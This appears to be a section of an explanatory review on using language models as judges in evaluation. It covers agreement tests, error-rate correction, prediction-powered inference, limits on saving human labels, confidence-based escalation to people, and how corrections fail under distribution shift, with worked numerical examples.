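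### What a good result means when people barely agree

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) used the test to check GPT-5-mini as a judge of persuasive writing. In the study, 288 people each read 10 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics, from a set of 50 pairs, and chose the more persuasive argument in each. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 72.0% of the pairs, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time.

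The judge did at least as well as the left-out person 84.1% of the time. Calderon and colleagues call this figure the advantage probability. It sounds high, but ties count in the judge's favour, and with only two options ties are common. The agreement figures are enough to work out what other judges would have scored:

| Who replaces the left-out person | Advantage probability |
|---|---|
| A coin toss | 67% (calculated) |
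| Another participant | 78% (calculated) |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.1% |
| A judge that always picks the majority's choice | 100% |

Two participants make the same choice, and so tie, 56% of the time. Each is equally likely to be ahead in the other 44%, so another participant would score 56% + 22% = 78%. A coin toss matches the left-out person half the time. When it doesn't match, it does better only if that person was in the minority, which happened 34.8% of the time. GPT-5-mini's score is 6 points above a typical participant's 78%, whereas comparing it with 50% would suggest a lead of 34 points.

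Even this lead is uncertain. GPT-5-mini sided with the majority on 36 of 50 pairs (72.0%, with a standard error of about 6 points), compared with 65.2% for a typical participant. Bamberger and colleagues also couldn't run the t-tests that decide whether a judge passes, because ten pairs per person are too few. Their result supports using the judge but isn't a formal pass.

On a third of the pairs, people agreed with each other only 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-5-mini's advantage probability on those pairs was still 83.4%. When people share almost no preference, a judge can do as well as any of them without learning anything about persuasion.

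*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a successor to the test that doesn't need the same annotators to label every item, so it also works for crowdsourced data. The procedure repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the judge passes if disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, rises by no more than 10%, with a margin for sampling error.

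This rule is looser when people disagree more. If people's alpha is 0.05, the rule allows it to fall by 0.095, to below zero, so even random labels can pass. In simulations, a random judge never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Bamberger and colleagues measured agreement of 0.118 among their participants.

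When people agree enough, the test seems to work well. One of the datasets consists of labelled photographs with known correct answers. On it, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases when they reasoned before answering, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. No judge passed on another set of persuasion judgements, where people's alpha was 0.31, so GPT-5-mini's result may not extend to other arguments.

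A pass also applies only to the annotators as a whole, not to each group among them. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the larger of two groups with different views usually passed, even though it ignored the smaller group. Researchers who care about both groups can test the judge on each one separately if they have at least three labels per item from each group.

### Correcting a win rate for known errors

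A judge that fails the test can still be useful if its errors are known. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe a correction that epidemiologists have long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true share of comparisons that system A wins according to people. The judge recognises a share q₁ of A's true wins and a share q₀ of its true losses. The judge then reports a win in two cases, when A really won and the judge noticed, and when A really lost and the judge didn't:

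reported win rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (reported win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge recognises 80% of true wins and 70% of true losses, and reports that A won 55% of the time. Then

θ = (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.50 = 50%

The two systems are tied. A appeared to be ahead because the judge missed more of A's losses than of A's wins.

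With these error rates, a system that lost every comparison would get a reported win rate of 30%, and one that won them all would get 80%. The correction rescales that 50-point range to 100 points, which doubles any sampling error in the reported rate. If the judge were no better than guessing, q₀ + q₁ would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from human labels. With 100 labelled comparisons, about 50 are true losses, so the estimate of q₀ has a standard error of 6.5 points. If the real q₀ were 75% instead of 70%, the corrected win rate would be 54.5%, and A would be ahead after all.

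### Prediction-powered inference

A simpler method doesn't estimate the two error rates separately. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over many comparisons and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a small labelled sample:

estimate = judge's average on many items + average of (human label − judge's label) on a few

Suppose a judge compares two systems on 10,000 instructions and gives A a win rate of 55%. People vote on a further 200 instructions, chosen at random, and give A 51%. The judge gives A 56% on the same 200. It overestimated A's win rate by 5 points on the labelled sample, so the corrected estimate is 55% − 5% = 50%.

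If the labelled sample is random, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. A bad judge only makes it less precise. The variance is

Var(judge's labels) / N + Var(human label − judge's label) / n

for N judged items and n labelled ones. With enough judge labels, the first term is negligible. The second can be larger than the variance from simply averaging the human labels, and in that case using the judge makes the estimate worse.

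To avoid this, researchers can choose how much weight λ to give the judge:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on many items − judge's average on the labelled items)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. The table applies the formulas from Chen and colleagues to the judge in the example above, with a true win rate of 50%, 100 human labels and unlimited judge labels.

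| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Average of the human labels alone | 5.0 points |
| Error-rate correction | 8.6 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 4.3 points |

This judge agrees with people on 75% of comparisons, yet the error-rate correction gives a much less precise estimate than the human labels alone. The correction uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence about the win rate. Chen and colleagues prove that basic prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. A researcher who already has a random labelled sample should therefore probably use the weighted version of prediction-powered inference.

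### How many human labels a judge can save

With unlimited judge labels and the best weight, the share of human labels saved equals the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's. For two equally common labels and a judge that makes both kinds of mistake equally often, an agreement rate of a corresponds to a correlation of 2a − 1, so

share of human labels saved = (2a − 1)²

In this case 2a − 1 is also Cohen's kappa, so the saving is kappa squared. Basic prediction-powered inference needs (1 − a)/0.25 times as many human labels as an estimate that uses only human labels.

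| Agreement with people | Saved with the best weight | Saved with the basic method |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 9% | −40% (more labels needed) |
| 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 85% | 49% | 40% |
| 95% | 81% | 80% |

At 65% agreement, about what AlpacaFarm's simulator achieved, a judge saves 90 human labels out of 1,000. At AlpacaFarm's prices, those 90 labels would have cost $27, the same as 2,250 labels from the simulator. The saving assumes far more judge labels than that, so the correction would barely have paid for itself. At 85% agreement, a judge would save 490 human labels, or $147.

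These figures mean that a researcher who wants a guarantee of unbiased results still has to pay for most of the human labels unless the judge agrees with people very closely, even though a model's judgement may cost a hundredth as much as a person's.

### A limit when the judge is weaker than the model

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited judge labels.

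For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of the model's answers correctly. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model. In the best case, all the judge's mistakes are correct answers that it marks wrong. Half of the answers it marks wrong are then right, and using the judge saves 44% of the human labels. If its mistakes are split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, the saving falls to 20%.

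The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the human labels are correct, and that they cover a random sample of the answers. It applies only to methods whose estimates are right on average. Someone willing to accept some bias could use fewer labels, but would have no guarantee of how large the bias is. If the judge scores answers on a continuous scale, a slightly weaker version of the limit applies.

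The limit matters most for laboratories testing new models, since the best available judge may well be weaker than the model it tests. In experiments on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found savings above one half only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. By the formula in the previous section, when the win rate is near 50%, a judge needs agreement above about 85% to save more than half, and few judges reach that on close comparisons.

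Dorner and colleagues also show that a fairly accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order if its scores aren't corrected. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Model X gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model Y gets those 80 right and 15 more. X's answers differ from the key on 5 questions, so it scores 95%. Y's differ on 15, so it scores 85%. A model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong, so the better model scores lower.

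### Sending uncertain cases to people

Developers can also accept the judge's decisions only when its confidence is high, instead of correcting an average. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap judge, passes the comparison to a stronger one if the first judge's confidence is too low, and leaves the case undecided if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low. People can then judge the undecided cases.

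The threshold here comes from human labels, whereas Dong and colleagues used a fixed certainty threshold for personas. The developer chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and collects a few hundred labelled comparisons. The procedure starts with a very high confidence threshold, lowers it step by step, and stops before the disagreement rate could plausibly exceed 15%.

Suppose 200 labelled comparisons are above some threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 10%, and with 90% confidence the true rate is below about 13%. That upper bound is under the target, so the threshold is acceptable. With 26 disagreements, the observed rate of 13% is still under the target, but the upper bound rises to nearly 17%, which is over it, so the threshold is not acceptable.

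Jung and colleagues measure a judge's confidence by asking it the same question five times, each time with example choices from a different annotator, and averaging the probabilities. On AlpacaEval comparisons, this reduced GPT-4 Turbo's average calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. Examples with random labels reduced it to 0.11, so most of the improvement there came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real people.

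On Chatbot Arena votes with a target of 85% agreement with people, the judges decided 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 Turbo made 17.5% of these decisions, and two cheaper models made the rest. When GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair without abstaining, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. Asking every judge five times cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once about each pair. Asking each judge once cost about a third less than GPT-4 Turbo alone and covered 60.9% of pairs.

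The guarantee covers average agreement on the cases that the judges decide, so any single verdict may be less than 85% likely to match people's. The guarantee doesn't apply to the 36.8% of cases that the judges leave undecided, which tend to be harder for people too. When several people judged the same pairs, an average of 81.5% sided with the majority on undecided cases, compared with 90.2% on decided ones.

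A guarantee about agreement doesn't ensure an accurate win rate either. If the judges decide 63.2% of comparisons, get 15% of those wrong, and every error favours the same system, that system's win rate will be 9.5 points too high, even if people judge all the other cases perfectly. Developers who want an accurate win rate also need human labels for a random sample of the cases the judges were confident about.

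### A stress test and a model of user votes

Some problems with a judge can be found before anyone collects human labels. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from RAND, an American research organisation, that tests a judge together with its rubric. The tool generates test cases designed to expose unreliable grading, such as answers with ambiguities or subtle differences, and runs the judge on them. Developers can configure the tests for their own benchmark.

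RAND's researchers argue that simple judges with a rubric often do as well as complicated ones, so evaluators need reliable judges more than complicated ones. The harness helps find judges whose verdicts change for bad reasons, but it can't replace the alternative annotator test, because a judge's verdicts can be stable and still differ from people's.

Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, took a different approach in July 2026 with AutoEval, a reward model trained on users' votes. AutoEval therefore learns directly from the kind of choice it has to predict. Arena keeps live voting as the final check, which is sensible because past votes can't show how users will react to a new model whose answers differ from anything they have voted on.

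### When a correction makes things worse

All these methods assume that the labelled sample resembles the cases the judge will evaluate. A developer can easily break this assumption by labelling answers from last month's model and reusing the correction for this month's.

Suppose the judge recognised 80% of the old model's true wins and 70% of its true losses. The new model writes in a style the judge tends to score highly, so the judge recognises 90% of its wins but only 60% of its losses. People are evenly split between the new model and its opponent.

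| Method | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|
| People | 50% |
| Judge, uncorrected | 65% |
| Judge, with the old error rates | 70% |
| Judge, with the old average difference subtracted | 60% |

The error-rate correction moves the estimate further from the true win rate, because it counts the judge's new bias as a difference in quality and then doubles it. Subtracting the old 5-point difference removes only a small part of the error. With either method, the error isn't apparent from the result, since 60% and 70% are both plausible win rates.

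Jung and colleagues tested this kind of change by setting their thresholds on some chatbots and evaluating others. They still met their targets more than 90% of the time, though the judge decided slightly fewer cases. This is encouraging, but all the chatbots came from the same collection of Arena votes. A model trained to please the judge could differ from these chatbots much more than they differ from each other.

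The mix of questions can change too. A judge may be accurate on maths but poor on creative writing, so error rates from a sample with a lot of maths will be wrong for users who mostly want stories. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) models the judge's error rates separately for different groups of answers, which helps if the developer knows which groups matter and has enough labels in each. The error-rate correction still works if the share of wins changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas the average difference between people and the judge usually changes with the share of wins.

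A different problem arises when the labels come from people other than the system's users. If students supply the labels for a system that doctors will use, prediction-powered inference gives an unbiased estimate of what students prefer. More student labels will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to what doctors prefer.

Developers need evidence beyond a judge's verdicts, such as human labels, to identify its biases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that developers can't use comparison data alone to separate an answer's quality from the judge's preferences about presentation. AlpacaEval's length correction, for example, depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the verdicts alone. The paper recommends testing such assumptions with a few trusted labels for each judge, feature and task, or by showing the judge the same content in different forms.

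For a new model, the safest approach is to have the relevant users label a fresh random sample of its answers. Prediction-powered inference then works without assuming that the judge makes similar errors on the new model and the old one, but the developer has to pay for new human labels each time. If the judge agrees with the users 75% of the time, the developer needs three quarters as many labels as in an evaluation without a judge.
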